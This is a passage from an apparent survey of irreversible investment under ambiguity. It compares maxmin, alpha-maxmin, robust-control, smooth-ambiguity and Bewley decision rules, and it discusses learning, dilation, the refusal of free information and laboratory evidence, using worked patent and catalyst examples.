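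### How far relative ambiguity explains the results

Miao and Wang's rule, that the direction depends on whether ambiguity reduces the value of investing or the value of waiting more, explains the effects of both a short project life and a lag. In the examples with a κ of 0.2, ambiguity lowers the threshold of project value by 22 per cent when there is no lag. It therefore delays investment if, at the same current profit or project value, it reduces what the investor expects to receive by more than 22 per cent, and hastens investment if the reduction is smaller. A five-year factory loses 9 per cent of its value, so ambiguity hastens investment, while a perpetual factory loses 33 per cent, so ambiguity delays it. Similarly, the expected lump sum falls by 18 per cent with a five-year lag, which hastens investment, and by 33 per cent with a ten-year lag, which delays it.

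A short-lived project exposes its owner to fewer years of ambiguity, so ambiguity can reduce the payoff from investing by less than it reduces the value of waiting. This can happen even when the level of ambiguity in any one year is the same before and after the firm invests, as in Trojanowska and Kort's model. They say their result has a different origin from Miao and Wang's because this level is constant, but the owner's total exposure still depends on how long the project lasts.

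The rule also gives the direction of the effect for each unit of capacity and for doubt about the frequency of crashes. It doesn't explain why crashes of known frequency cause delay, because that delay comes from ordinary risk. It doesn't cover learning either. Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, study a firm with a single prior that learns about an unknown drift while it waits. This learning gives the firm a reason to delay even without ambiguity aversion.

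The rule explains the effect of competition least completely. Relative ambiguity explains why the ambiguity-averse firm is reluctant to invest first, but its confident rival delays because of what each firm expects the other to do.

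## Does the result depend on judging by the worst case?

Under the maxmin rule, a firm with a patent plans as if profit will always grow at the lowest rate it considers plausible. Few people are that cautious, and economists have developed other rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities. Some give weight to favourable priors, while others count a prior for less the further it lies from the reference distribution. Ambiguity aversion still delays the use of the patent under most of these rules. The calculations below reuse the patent's numbers with κ = 0.2, so the drift could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.06.

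### Weighing the best case against the worst

The alpha-maxmin rule values an option at a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Let w be the weight on the worst case, so that w = 1 gives the maxmin rule. Schröder, in *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind*, applies this rule to the patent, partly because a survey by Amar Bhidé found that successful entrepreneurs show very little ambiguity aversion. A factory with a current profit of π is then worth

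π × [w / (ρ − μ + κσ) + (1 − w) / (ρ − μ − κσ)].

Each unit of yearly profit is worth 12.5 without ambiguity, 8.3 in the worst case and 25 in the best. With equal weights on the two cases it is worth 16.7, so ambiguity makes the factory a third more valuable. This happens because growth compounds, so faster growth adds more value than an equal slowdown removes. Ambiguity lowers the factory's value only if w, the weight on the worst case, is above ½ + κσ / [2(ρ − μ)], which is 0.75 here. This threshold approaches 1 as the best-case drift approaches the discount rate. Schröder concludes that once ambiguity is large enough, even a slightly optimistic firm will value a project more highly as ambiguity grows further.

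The gain comes mostly from profits in the distant future. If the factory lasts only five years, equal weights raise its value by 0.6 per cent, and any w above 0.53 lowers it.

A more valuable project doesn't always lead to earlier investment. Schröder's finding that ambiguity often makes entrepreneurs more eager to invest comes from a choice between investing now and never. For a firm that can wait, he solves only the extreme cases of pure pessimism, where the firm invests later than it would without ambiguity, and pure optimism, where it invests sooner. If the firm gives weight to both the worst and best cases, its decision rule is inconsistent over time, so the usual method of working backwards fails.

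One can still calculate when a firm with mixed weights would stop delaying construction. Suppose it considers plans to build when profit first reaches a target, values each plan by the alpha-maxmin rule, and reconsiders at every moment. With equal weights and a current profit of 5, the best target is 13.7. By the time profit reaches 13.7, the best target has risen to 15.3, and the firm builds at 15.5. The target rises because the worst case matters more as profit approaches it. When the target is distant, the worst case hardly affects the plan's value, since profit would probably never reach the target under slow growth.

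| Weight on the worst case, w | Value of a factory per unit of profit | Threshold of current profit, now or never | Threshold of current profit, free to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.25 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| No ambiguity | 12.5 | 8.0 | 14.5 |

With equal weights, the firm values the factory more than a firm without ambiguity does, yet it builds later. Fast growth makes a factory more valuable whether the firm builds it now or later, so most of the extra value gives the firm no reason to build sooner. In this example, ambiguity delays construction whenever w is above about 0.26, but it lowers the factory's value only when w is above 0.75.

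Schröder also suggests that optimism narrows the gap between real options theory and the net-present-value rule, because in his example it lowers the current profit at which the firm builds by more than 10 per cent. But he measures that gap against the net-present-value rule of a firm without ambiguity. By the optimist's own estimate of value, the gap is wider, because the factory must be worth 3.2 times its cost before the optimist builds, compared with 1.8 times for a firm without ambiguity.

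The inconsistency arises because the firm weighs two whole futures, one in which growth is always slow and one in which it is always fast. In proving this, Schröder mistakenly treats a good period followed by a bad one as equivalent to the reverse order. The two orders give the same profit at a given date only if the periods are equally long. His conclusion doesn't depend on that step.

A firm could avoid the inconsistency by weighing the two cases again in each short period. It would then plan for a single drift of μ + (1 − 2w)κσ. With equal weights, the κσ term would vanish, and ambiguity would affect neither value nor timing. With w above one half, the firm would act like a maxmin firm with a smaller κ, so it would value the patent less and build later.

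### Changing the odds of each shock

Roubaud, Lapied and Kast (2010), in *Real Options under Choquet-Brownian Ambiguity*, also apply the firm's attitude step by step. In each short period, a firm that trusts its odds gives an upward and a downward shock a weight of one half each. Under ambiguity, it gives each shock a capacity of c and values the period by weighting the better outcome by c and the worse one by 1 − c. The firm is averse to ambiguity if c is below one half and likes ambiguity if c is above one half. In continuous time, it plans for a drift of μ + (2c − 1)σ and a volatility of σ√(4c(1 − c)).

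When c is 0.4, the drift is −0.02, the same as in the worst case when κ is 0.2, and the volatility falls from 0.2 to 0.196. The firm builds at a current profit of 16.8, compared with 16.9 under the maxmin rule. When c is 0.6, it builds at 12.8. In their simulations, Roubaud and colleagues also find that ambiguity-averse firms build later than ambiguity-neutral ones, and ambiguity-seeking firms build sooner. They show that greater risk makes a finished project worth less to an ambiguity-averse firm and more to an ambiguity-seeking one.

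Any c other than one half lowers the volatility, whether the firm dislikes or likes ambiguity. The lower volatility is hard to interpret as a belief, because a firm can measure volatility from its own record of profits. But at moderate values of c, the change is too small to matter much.

### Putting a price on pessimism

Under kappa-ignorance, the firm takes every drift within its limits equally seriously and ignores every drift outside them. Robust control replaces these limits with a penalty. In *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* (Flor and Hesel, 2011), an imaginary opponent chooses the drift to minimize the investor's value plus a penalty that grows as the drift moves away from the reference distribution. Lowering the drift by σu adds a penalty of u²/(2Ψ) per unit of time. A larger Ψ reduces this penalty, so it represents an investor with less trust in the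 reference distribution.

To get an exact solution, Flor and Hesel set Ψ equal to a constant θ divided by the option value. For a lump-sum payoff and a fixed cost, the threshold of project value is then βI / (β − 1), where β solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − ½θσ²β² = ρ.

Setting θ to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 180.9 to 159.8, the same effect as setting κ to 0.08 under the maxmin rule. As θ approaches 1, the threshold falls to the project's cost of 100. Ambiguity therefore leads to earlier investment, as it does for other lump-sum payoffs.

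One can extend Flor and Hesel's method to a flow of profit, which they don't consider, by dividing θ by the factory's value once the firm has built. A unit of profit is then worth 1 / (ρ − μ + ½θσ²), or 11.6 when θ is 0.3, and the threshold of current profit falls from 14.5 to 13.7. Ambiguity makes the patent holder build sooner, the opposite of Nishimura and Ozaki's result.

This happens because the opponent distorts the drift more before the firm builds than afterwards. A shock changes the value of an option by a larger percentage than the value of a factory, so a distortion does more harm for the same penalty while the firm waits. With a θ of 0.3, the opponent lowers the drift by 3.2 percentage points before the firm builds and by 1.2 points afterwards. Waiting is therefore more ambiguous than building, and Miao and Wang's rule implies that the firm should build sooner.

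This reversal depends on how the penalty is scaled, and Flor and Hesel chose their scaling partly for convenience. They show that a different scaling, in which Ψ is θ divided by the product of the project's value and the slope of the option value, gives exactly the solution for kappa-ignorance with κ = ½θσ. Using this scaling for the factory as well makes the patent holder wait longer again. Economists who use a penalty therefore need to justify its scaling before they draw conclusions about timing.

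Flor and Hesel also let the project's cost vary at random. In their example, an investor without ambiguity aversion invests when the project is worth 2.32 times its cost. Doubt about how the cost will grow lowers this threshold only to 2.29, while equal doubt about the project's value lowers it to 1.79. If value and cost tend to rise together, slower growth of the value in the worst case comes with slower growth of the cost, which partly offsets the harm. Higher volatility of the project's value can then lower the threshold, but it raises the threshold when the correlation is negative.

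Some firms can offset part of a project's risk by trading a related asset, as an oil company can with oil futures. In *Ambiguity Aversion in Real Options*, Jaimungal models a firm that also doubts the return on this asset. After it invests in the project, the firm holds 1/(1 + ε) times as much of the asset as it would without ambiguity, where ε is its degree of ambiguity aversion. *Irreversible investments and ambiguity aversion* (2017) reports that ambiguity can make such investors act earlier or later. The direction depends on whether they doubt the behaviour of the project's value or that of the hedging asset.

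### Averaging over the priors

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses all the priors. The person gives each prior P_i a probability m_i of being the right one, and values an option f at

Σ m_i φ(E_i[u(f)]),

where E_i is the expectation under P_i. The function φ is concave if the person dislikes ambiguity, so a prior with a low expected payoff lowers the total by more than an equally good one raises it. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches maxmin. The probabilities m_i describe what the person believes and φ describes the attitude to ambiguity, whereas κ mixes the two.

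Suppose the firm thinks the drift is permanently either −0.02 or 0.06, with equal probability. A unit of profit is then worth either 8.3 or 25. A firm that is neutral towards ambiguity values it at the average, 16.7. An ambiguity-averse firm whose φ is the logarithm values it at 14.4, which is still more than the 12.5 it would be worth to a firm sure of a drift of 0.02. With the more sharply curved φ(x) = −1/x, the value falls to 12.5.

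Whether ambiguity makes a project less attractive thus depends on the comparison. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Heal, Flammer and colleagues, 2025) compares an ambiguity-averse investor with one who averages over the same priors. It shows that, in a choice between investing and not investing, the ambiguity-averse investor rejects some projects that the other would accept, and accepts none that the other would reject. An ambiguity-averse investor close to indifference weights each prior by m_i φ′(E_i), which gives more weight to priors with low returns. The paper reaches a similar conclusion for the maxmin rule but doesn't study timing.

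Timing is difficult in the smooth model because the model is rarely consistent over time. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024; final version 2025) study a person who learns at an intermediate date which of two events has occurred. They identify when she carries out her original plan and also ignores payoffs that are no longer possible. Unless one of the two stages has no ambiguity, φ must have the form −e^(−γx), up to a constant and a scale factor, which means that adding the same sure amount to every payoff never changes a choice. The logarithm in the patent example does not have this form. Her beliefs must also be such that how she ranks the options after an event does not depend on how probable that event was.

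A second difficulty is that the effect of ambiguity can vanish in continuous time. Over a short interval dt, two priors with different drifts imply expected gains that differ by an amount proportional to dt. For small differences, the penalty for ambiguity is proportional to the variance of these expected gains, and therefore to dt². The total penalty over a year then shrinks to zero as dt does. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* preserves the effect by letting ambiguity aversion grow as the interval shrinks. In that model, ambiguity leads managers to adjust their stocks sooner.

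Other work gives up step-by-step valuation. In *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, the owner chooses a plan at the start and is bound by it. In *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an investor in shares and rewrite her problem as that of an ambiguity-neutral person with a more pessimistic prior. She updates this prior by Bayes' rule, so she has no reason to change her plan. But the prior is derived from the problem as it looked at the start, and she stays consistent only if she doesn't later begin again from her original beliefs, since she could then arrive at a different prior.

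### Keeping the status quo

In the 1980s Truman Bewley proposed a rule that doesn't require people to rank every pair of options. Someone who follows it prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set. When the ranking differs from prior to prior, the person keeps the status quo.

The patent holder's status quo is to wait. The firm would build at a current profit of 12.9 if it were sure the drift was 0.06, and at 16.9 if it were sure the drift was −0.02. Building is better than waiting under all its priors only once profit reaches 16.9, which is also the threshold under the maxmin rule.

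The rules differ for a lump-sum payoff. An investor who was sure of a drift of −0.02 would invest at a project value of 140.8, which is also the maxmin threshold. One who was sure of a drift of 0.06 would wait for 322.5, which is also the threshold under Bewley's rule. Without ambiguity, the threshold is 180.9. Under Bewley's rule, ambiguity therefore delays investment for both lump sums and flows of profit, so the contrast between them disappears.

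The delay depends on waiting being the status quo. Suppose the firm has already announced that it will build and is deciding whether to cancel before paying for the project. It would cancel only if current profit were below 12.9, where waiting is better under all its priors. Between 12.9 and 16.9 it would stick to whatever it had already decided. Bewley's rule doesn't determine what counts as the status quo, and a new decision may have no obvious one.

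The rule also doesn't explain the usual choice between Ellsberg's two urns. Each urn offers the better bet under some of the priors, so someone who already held a ticket for either would keep it.

### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. They suggested that people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply a sensible habit of avoiding bets with unknown odds, since in ordinary life the person offering such a bet may have rigged it. They also argued that ambiguity-averse people behave strangely over time, for example by abandoning their own plans or turning down free information.

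Savochkin and colleagues explain that if a person always carries out her plans and always ignores payoffs that are no longer possible, however information might arrive, her choices must obey Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a preference between two options cannot depend on outcomes that they share. Many people violate it when they choose between bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Bade (2016) makes a stronger claim in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, that people who carry out every plan that was optimal at the start cannot be distinguished from people with a single prior.

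Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that an ambiguity-averse person has to give up one of these requirements, but that doing so need not be irrational. Someone who expects to change her mind can take that into account today, as the person in Riedel's stopping example could by stopping at once. Bade suggests requiring only that people carry out any optimal plan that doesn't involve randomizing. This weaker requirement leaves room for ambiguity aversion. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that consistency should apply only to the contingencies a person envisages and plans for. On this view, a bettor who never expected to hear whether the ball was green doesn't break a plan if the news changes her choice.

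These replies answer the charge of incoherence, which the standard investment models avoid anyway by using rectangular sets. A maxmin firm may still give up too much value to protect itself against the worst case. The next table shows the patent's value at a current profit of 10 if the firm builds when profit reaches one of three targets and the drift turns out to be low, medium or high.

| True drift | Build at 12.9 | Build at 14.5 | Build at 16.9 |
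|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 34.4 |
| 0.06 | 153.8 | 153.2 | 150.7 |

Compared with building at 14.5, building at the maxmin target of 16.9 gains 0.9 if growth is slow, but loses 1.0 if the reference distribution is right and 2.5 if growth is fast. A firm that thought the three drifts equally likely would do best with the target of 14.5. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* similarly objects that planning for the worst case may suit catastrophic climate risks but can mean missing good opportunities in ordinary investment decisions.

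The maxmin target, though, loses less than 3 per cent of the patent's value if the reference distribution is right, much less than the 14 per cent that the target of 14.5 loses if growth is slow. A firm that can't say how likely slow growth is, and that would be in trouble if it happened, could reasonably choose either target.

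## What changes when waiting brings information?

The patent holder in Nishimura and Ozaki's model observes profit every day but never learns its drift, the rate at which it tends to grow. With a κ of 0.2, the patent holder initially believes the drift could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.06, and ten years of observations don't narrow that range. Kappa-ignorance lets the drift change at every moment, so past growth doesn't help predict future growth.

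A firm that believed the drift was constant would narrow this range as its records grew. If a κ of 0.2 stands for the standard error after 25 years of data, ten more years would lower it to 0.17. The threshold of current profit would then fall only from 16.9 to 16.5, if the firm's best estimate stayed the same and it ignored any later learning. Firms learn about drift so slowly that leaving learning out makes little difference to the patent's threshold. Learning matters more when evidence comes quickly, as it can from a pilot plant or a drug trial, and when the firm deliberately waits for it.

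### What expected news is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, pointed out that keeping a choice open is usually better if one option is irreversible and news will arrive before the next chance to choose. The extra value from the expected news is called quasi-option value.

Suppose the firm in Pindyck's widget factory example will wait a year but must decide today whether to build then. It would choose to build, and that plan would be worth $272.7. If it can decide after seeing next year's price, waiting is worth $386.4. The difference, $113.6, is the quasi-option value, which equals the loss the firm expects to avoid by not building if the price falls. Compared with building today, the value of waiting is only $86.4, because the delay itself costs $27.3.

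Suppose the firm doesn't know the chance of a price rise and judges each plan by the lowest chance it considers plausible. If that is 0.4 instead of 0.5, both plans are worth less, but the quasi-option value rises to $136.4 because the loss that news would prevent is more likely. The quasi-option value peaks at about $175 when the lowest chance is 0.23. Below that, a firm without news wouldn't build at all, so news is useful only if it reveals a price rise, which the firm now thinks unlikely. At a lowest chance of 0.1, the quasi-option value falls to $77.3.

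Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, propose a measure that always rises with ambiguity. They imagine an optimistic dealer whose highest and lowest expected values for an asset correspond to its ask and bid prices in the market. They value the investment opportunity once with data on ask prices and once with data on bid prices, and take the larger result. Their example is a 20-year lease on an offshore oil field that would cost $1,600 million to develop and is worth $1,516 million. They value the right to wait at $38.9 million using ask prices and $38.5 million using bid prices. (Their formula and inputs actually give about $90.0 million and $88.9 million.)

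The measure rises with ambiguity because Basili and Fontini take the larger of the two values. A maxmin investor would take the smaller one and reach the opposite conclusion. The bid–ask spread is a doubtful measure of ambiguity because it also covers dealers' costs. The formula values the whole option, without separating the part that comes from news.

### Evidence that widens a range

A person who gets news about the odds themselves must also decide how to revise a set of priors. Under prior-by-prior updating, they revise every prior by Bayes' rule and keep them all. Evidence can then move the priors further apart as well as closer together.

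*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. The chance of black is exactly one half, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other. If someone then reveals that the coin picked urn X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn could hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. The same happens if the coin picked urn Y.

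Dilation occurs when a probability that was precise, or lay in a narrow range, spreads over a wider range whatever the news turns out to be. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with a familiar result about the value of free information.

That result is I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a person with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a choice. Looking lets her pick the best action for each piece of news instead of one action for all of them. For example, suppose a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, and she knows that all the black marbles are in urn X. Without news she would bet, for an expected gain of 1. If she first hears which urn it is, she bets only if it is urn X, and her expected gain is 1.5.

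### Refusing free information

A maxmin chooser who doesn't know how the marbles are divided will take the same bet if she hears no news, because the chance of black is one half and she expects to gain 1. If she learns which urn the coin picked, the bet loses 1 in the worst case, so she will decline it and get nothing. She foresees this, so she would pay up to 1 to avoid finding out.

She refuses information only if it would make her drop a plan that she now thinks good. Dilation alone isn't enough. If she knew that each urn held between three and seven black marbles, the news would still dilate her probability of black, to a range from 0.3 to 0.7. But the bet would be worth at least 0.2 at every point in that range, so she would bet anyway and the news would do no harm. She would also lose nothing by listening if she could bind herself to bet regardless of the news, because she could not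 then drop the plan.

Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people who hold a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. Many philosophers and economists instead regard paying to avoid information as a sign that something is wrong with the set of priors, the decision rule or both.

Peter Wakker's 1988 work, as Bradley and Steele explain, shows that people can prefer to refuse information under any rule that ranks all options but violates the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B when each is mixed with the same third prize. If she learns that the third prize is out of the running, she will choose A. She now prefers the mixture containing B, so she would rather choose it without learning this. The maxmin rule is one of many that allow such reversals.

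Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined several cases in 2008 in which someone refuses seemingly free news. In some, the news isn't really free. Someone who hears the end of a detective story loses part of the pleasure of reading it, so even a Bayesian could refuse to listen. This doesn't explain the refusal in the urn example, where the news changes none of the payoffs. Seidenfeld attributes that refusal to the maxmin rule, not to the use of a set of probabilities.

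Bradley and Steele agree, and defend a more permissive rule. It rules out an option only if some other option is better under every prior, much like Bewley's rule without the status quo. They prove that it never requires anyone to refuse free information, though it sometimes permits refusal. By Good's theorem, learning would be at least as good as not learning under any single prior if that prior also governed the later choice. The rule always permits the later choices that are best under that prior, so not learning can't be better than learning under every prior.

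In the urn example, under a prior that puts all the black marbles in urn X, learning is worth between −0.5 and 1.5, depending on which bets the decision maker later accepts. Not learning is worth 1, so she may choose either. This avoids an odd instruction but gives an investor little guidance about whether to commission a survey.

A rectangular set of priors also removes her refusal to hear which urn it is. Making the set rectangular means adding priors under which both urns are short of black marbles, although she knows there are ten. She would then decline the bet even without the news, so she would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

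### Testing for too long, or stopping too soon

In most investment problems, information is costly and arrives gradually. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) studies a maxmin decision-maker who pays for information until she takes one of two irreversible actions. She updates her original set of priors prior by prior, without making it rectangular. Her plans can therefore be inconsistent over time, but she foresees this and allows for it.

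Suppose a firm has to build one of two plants. The novel plant earns 100 if a new catalyst works and nothing if it doesn't. The conventional plant earns 100 if the catalyst fails and nothing if it works, because rivals using the catalyst would undercut it. Tests cost 1 a month. If the catalyst works, the tests prove it at a rate of 10 per cent a month, and if it doesn't, they never give a conclusive result.

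Let p be the probability that the catalyst works. As long as no proof arrives, p falls at a rate of 0.1p(1 − p) a month. Another month of tests costs 1 and has a 0.1p chance of producing a proof, which would save the firm from losing 100. A firm with a single prior therefore stops testing when p reaches 0.1. If p starts at 0.5, the firm stops after 22 months without a proof and builds the conventional plant.

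Now suppose the firm thinks p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. At the start, its best plan is to test for at most 21 months. This plan is worth 79 whether the catalyst works or not. If the catalyst fails, the firm spends 21 on tests and earns 100. If it works, the firm usually gets proof early but has a 12 per cent chance of giving up too soon and building the wrong plant.

After 21 months without a proof, the firm's probabilities that the catalyst works range from about 0.08 to 0.16. It had planned to build the conventional plant now, but the worst case for building is the highest probability, and at 0.16 another month of tests is worth its cost. The firm therefore abandons its plan and tests until the highest probability falls to 0.1, in month 26. Under the priors it started with, this longer search has a worst-case value of 77.7, compared with 79 for the original plan.

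The worst case switches because the firm at first mainly fears paying for months of tests on a catalyst that doesn't work, but near the end mainly fears giving up on one that does. Auster and colleagues compare this to a theorist who can't stop trying to prove a theorem after many failures, and suggest that ambiguity aversion may explain some behaviour that looks like the sunk-cost fallacy.

With a wider range of priors, the search would last even longer, and a firm that foresees this may want to stop early. If the prior probability that the catalyst works ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the range falls to between 0.14 and 0.48 after about nine months without a proof. From then on, the firm will test for up to 21 more months, which is worth 79 whether the catalyst works or fails. Slightly earlier, it faces more than 21 months of tests, which is worth less if the catalyst fails, so the lowest probability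 is the worst case for testing. At 0.14, building the conventional plant at once is worth 86, so the firm would rather stop. But if it were certain to stop, the worst case would be the highest probability. At 0.48, building the conventional plant is worth only 52, so the firm would rather test.

Neither course is stable, so the firm randomizes. Between about month 3 and month 9, it stops testing and builds the conventional plant with a probability of a little over 2 per cent a month. This saves on tests if the catalyst fails, but sometimes leads to the wrong plant if it works. The stopping rate is just high enough to make the firm's expected payoff the same whether or not the catalyst works. Every prior then gives the same expected payoff, so randomizing works as a hedge, like splitting a stake between red and black in Ellsberg's unknown urn.

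The next table gives the solution for several ranges of priors, for a firm that never gets a proof.

| Initial probability that the catalyst works | When the firm may stop early | Chance that it stops early | Month in which it stops otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exactly | Never | 0 | 22 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Never | 0 | 26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Months 3 to 9 | 14% | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Months 0 to 23 | 44% | 44 |

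Early stopping appears once the range is wider than about 0.35 to 0.65. Auster and colleagues prove for the general model that more ambiguity then makes both very short and very long searches more likely. They also find that more ambiguity makes the length of the search depend less on the project's true quality. A firm with a single accurate prior soon gives up on a poor prospect, while a very ambiguity-averse firm may test a poor prospect for longer than a good one.

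The firm stops early only because it expects that it would later break its plan. Without that foresight, it would only test for too long. Randomizing helps only if the firm treats the true odds as fixed beforehand. It gives no protection if the firm fears that the odds will be the worst possible for whatever it ends up doing. Auster and colleagues show that, with enough ambiguity, such a firm still stops early, but only at a single moment, and testing is optimal just before and just after it.

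The most important condition for the theory of investment is that the novel plant earns more if the catalyst works and the conventional plant earns more if it fails. If the conventional plant earned the same amount either way, the lowest probability that the catalyst works would always be the worst case, and the firm would behave exactly like one with that single prior. It would never break its plan, and it would give up sooner than a firm with a prior in the middle of the range. A patent holder whose only alternative is not to build is in this position, so in the model it has no reason to search for too long.

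### Sampling more, and then not at all

Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, study a decision-maker who never breaks her plans. They extend Chen and Epstein's continuous-time model so that the range of possible drifts at each moment comes from her updated priors. This range narrows as the evidence becomes decisive, which does not happen under kappa-ignorance.

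Their main example adds learning to Ellsberg's two urns, here with red and blue balls. A winning bet pays 1, so a bet on the known urn is worth ½. In the unknown urn, the proportion of red balls is either ½ + α or ½ − α, and the person thinks the chance that it is the higher one could be anything from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. Before betting, she can pay c per unit of time to watch a signal

Z_t = θt + σB_t,

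where θ is α if red balls are in the majority and −α if blue ones are, and B is a Brownian motion. A high Z is evidence for red and a low Z is evidence for blue.

If she samples, she continues until Z reaches a fixed distance from zero in either direction, then bets on the colour the signal favours. More ambiguity increases that distance, so she samples for longer. But if ε is above a cutoff, she doesn't sample at all and bets on the known urn immediately. The table shows this for α = 0.25, σ = 1 and c = 0.001. The last column is the most she would pay at the start for the opportunity to sample.

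| Ambiguity, ε | Average time spent sampling | Value of the opportunity to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.186 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.047 |
| Above 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As with the patent, ambiguity lowers the value of the opportunity and makes the person wait longer to act. Epstein and Ji give two reasons for the longer wait. Before any sampling, the worst-case value of a bet on the unknown urn is ½ − αε, so with a larger ε she needs more evidence to give up the known urn. A short sample would never change her choice, so only a long one is useful.

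Ambiguity also makes her expect less from the evidence. Whenever the signal favours one colour, she predicts its next movement using the prior that gives the other colour the most weight. In the worst case, the signal therefore tends to move back towards zero, and she expects to pay for sampling for a long time before it becomes decisive. The cutoff is the ε at which the expected benefit of a long sample no longer covers its cost.

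Formally, let

l(r) = 2 log(r / (1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r),

and let r̂ be the solution of l(r̂) = 2α³ / (cσ²). She refuses to sample when (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂. A larger bias, cheaper sampling or a less noisy signal raises r̂, so she will then sample despite more ambiguity. As long as sampling costs anything at all, r̂ is below 1, and enough ambiguity will make her refuse.

The cutoff can be very low. It is 0.0488 in Epstein and Ji's numerical example, where α = 0.125, σ = 1 and c = 0.01. A person with an ε of 0.05 values a bet on the unknown urn at 0.494, hardly less than a bet on the known urn, yet she refuses to sample. Below the cutoff, ambiguity increases the average sampling time by less than 0.5 per cent. So when information is expensive relative to what it can reveal, the main effect of ambiguity is to stop people from learning.

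In this model, someone who has started sampling never goes back to the known urn. She is certain that the bias is either α or −α, so she learns nothing from a signal near zero and is in the same position as when she chose to start. Epstein and Ji conjecture that this would change if she also thought the unknown urn might be evenly split, because a long run of weak signals would then be evidence that there was little to gain.

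### Why the two models differ

In both models, the person updates prior by prior and pays a constant cost for information. The models differ in what she does when the worst case changes. In Epstein and Ji's model, she starts from a rectangular set of priors, so her plan already allows for a different worst-case prior after each piece of news. She therefore won't want to change the plan later, and never needs to randomize. In Auster and colleagues' model, the set isn't rectangular, and she treats her later self as someone whose choices she can predict but not control.

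Epstein and Ji's bettor refuses to sample because she expects to learn too slowly, whereas the firm with the catalyst stops early because it expects to go on testing for too long. The firm also has no safe alternative like the known urn. If testing costs less than 2.5 a month, no amount of ambiguity would make the firm refuse to test at all, but the bettor refuses to sample once ambiguity is high enough, however little the samples cost.

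The models' results are most similar when they address the same problem. Epstein and Ji also consider a choice between two hypotheses with no safe alternative, and Auster and colleagues extend their own model to the same kind of gradual signal. When the payoffs are symmetric and ambiguity is small, the person in both models may stop even though someone with any single prior from her set would continue. Epstein and Ji conclude that checking a decision against each prior separately overstates the case for more evidence. When ambiguity is large and information costs little, Auster and colleagues find random stopping in the middle of the range, while Epstein and Ji still find one stopping point on each side.

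Epstein and Ji present their model as advice, and question why anyone would recommend a rule that makes people plan strategically against their future selves. Auster and colleagues want to explain the indecision and haste people show. A company that sets its testing policy in advance has good reason to prefer the consistent model, if it can accept the extra priors. A company whose board meets each month and reconsiders the worst case from scratch is more like the firm with the catalyst, and could gain from setting a limit on testing that the board can't later extend.

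## What do experiments and market data show?

According to the theory, ambiguity makes people act sooner when acting brings a lump sum, and later when it brings a lasting flow of profit. Market data rarely allow a clean test, because researchers can't see what an investor knew about the odds when she decided. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters choose what their subjects know.

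Some earlier experiments studied investment timing under risk. In 2009, Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson found that subjects moved towards the best investment rule with practice. In 2010, John List and Michael Haigh found support for the principle that the decision to wait depends on possible bad news, not possible good news. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort added ambiguity in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (2013), and their subjects did the opposite of what the theory predicts.

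### An investment that may vanish

In Della Seta and colleagues' game, a subject can pay €10 for a project whose value starts at €9.80 and grows by 3 per cent a second. When she invests, she receives the project's value minus the cost. But the opportunity can expire at any moment, and then she gets nothing. At the start of each round, the computer secretly picks one of two expiry rates, 5 or 10 per cent a second.

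Let V be the project's value, μ its growth rate and C its cost. By waiting one more second, the subject gains μV if the opportunity survives and loses V − C if it doesn't. If she is risk-neutral, she should invest when

μV = λ(V − C),

where λ is the expiry rate she currently expects. If she knew the rate was 10 per cent, her threshold of project value would be €14.29. If she knew it was 5 per cent, it would be €25.

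A subject can learn about the rate while she waits, because the longer an opportunity survives, the more likely it is to have the low rate. If p is the probability of the low rate, then by Bayes' rule p rises at a speed of p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rates. In the Benchmark treatment, subjects know that the two rates are equally likely. The expected rate starts at 7.5 per cent and falls to 6.2 per cent after about 23 seconds, when the project is worth €19.32 and a risk-neutral subject should invest.

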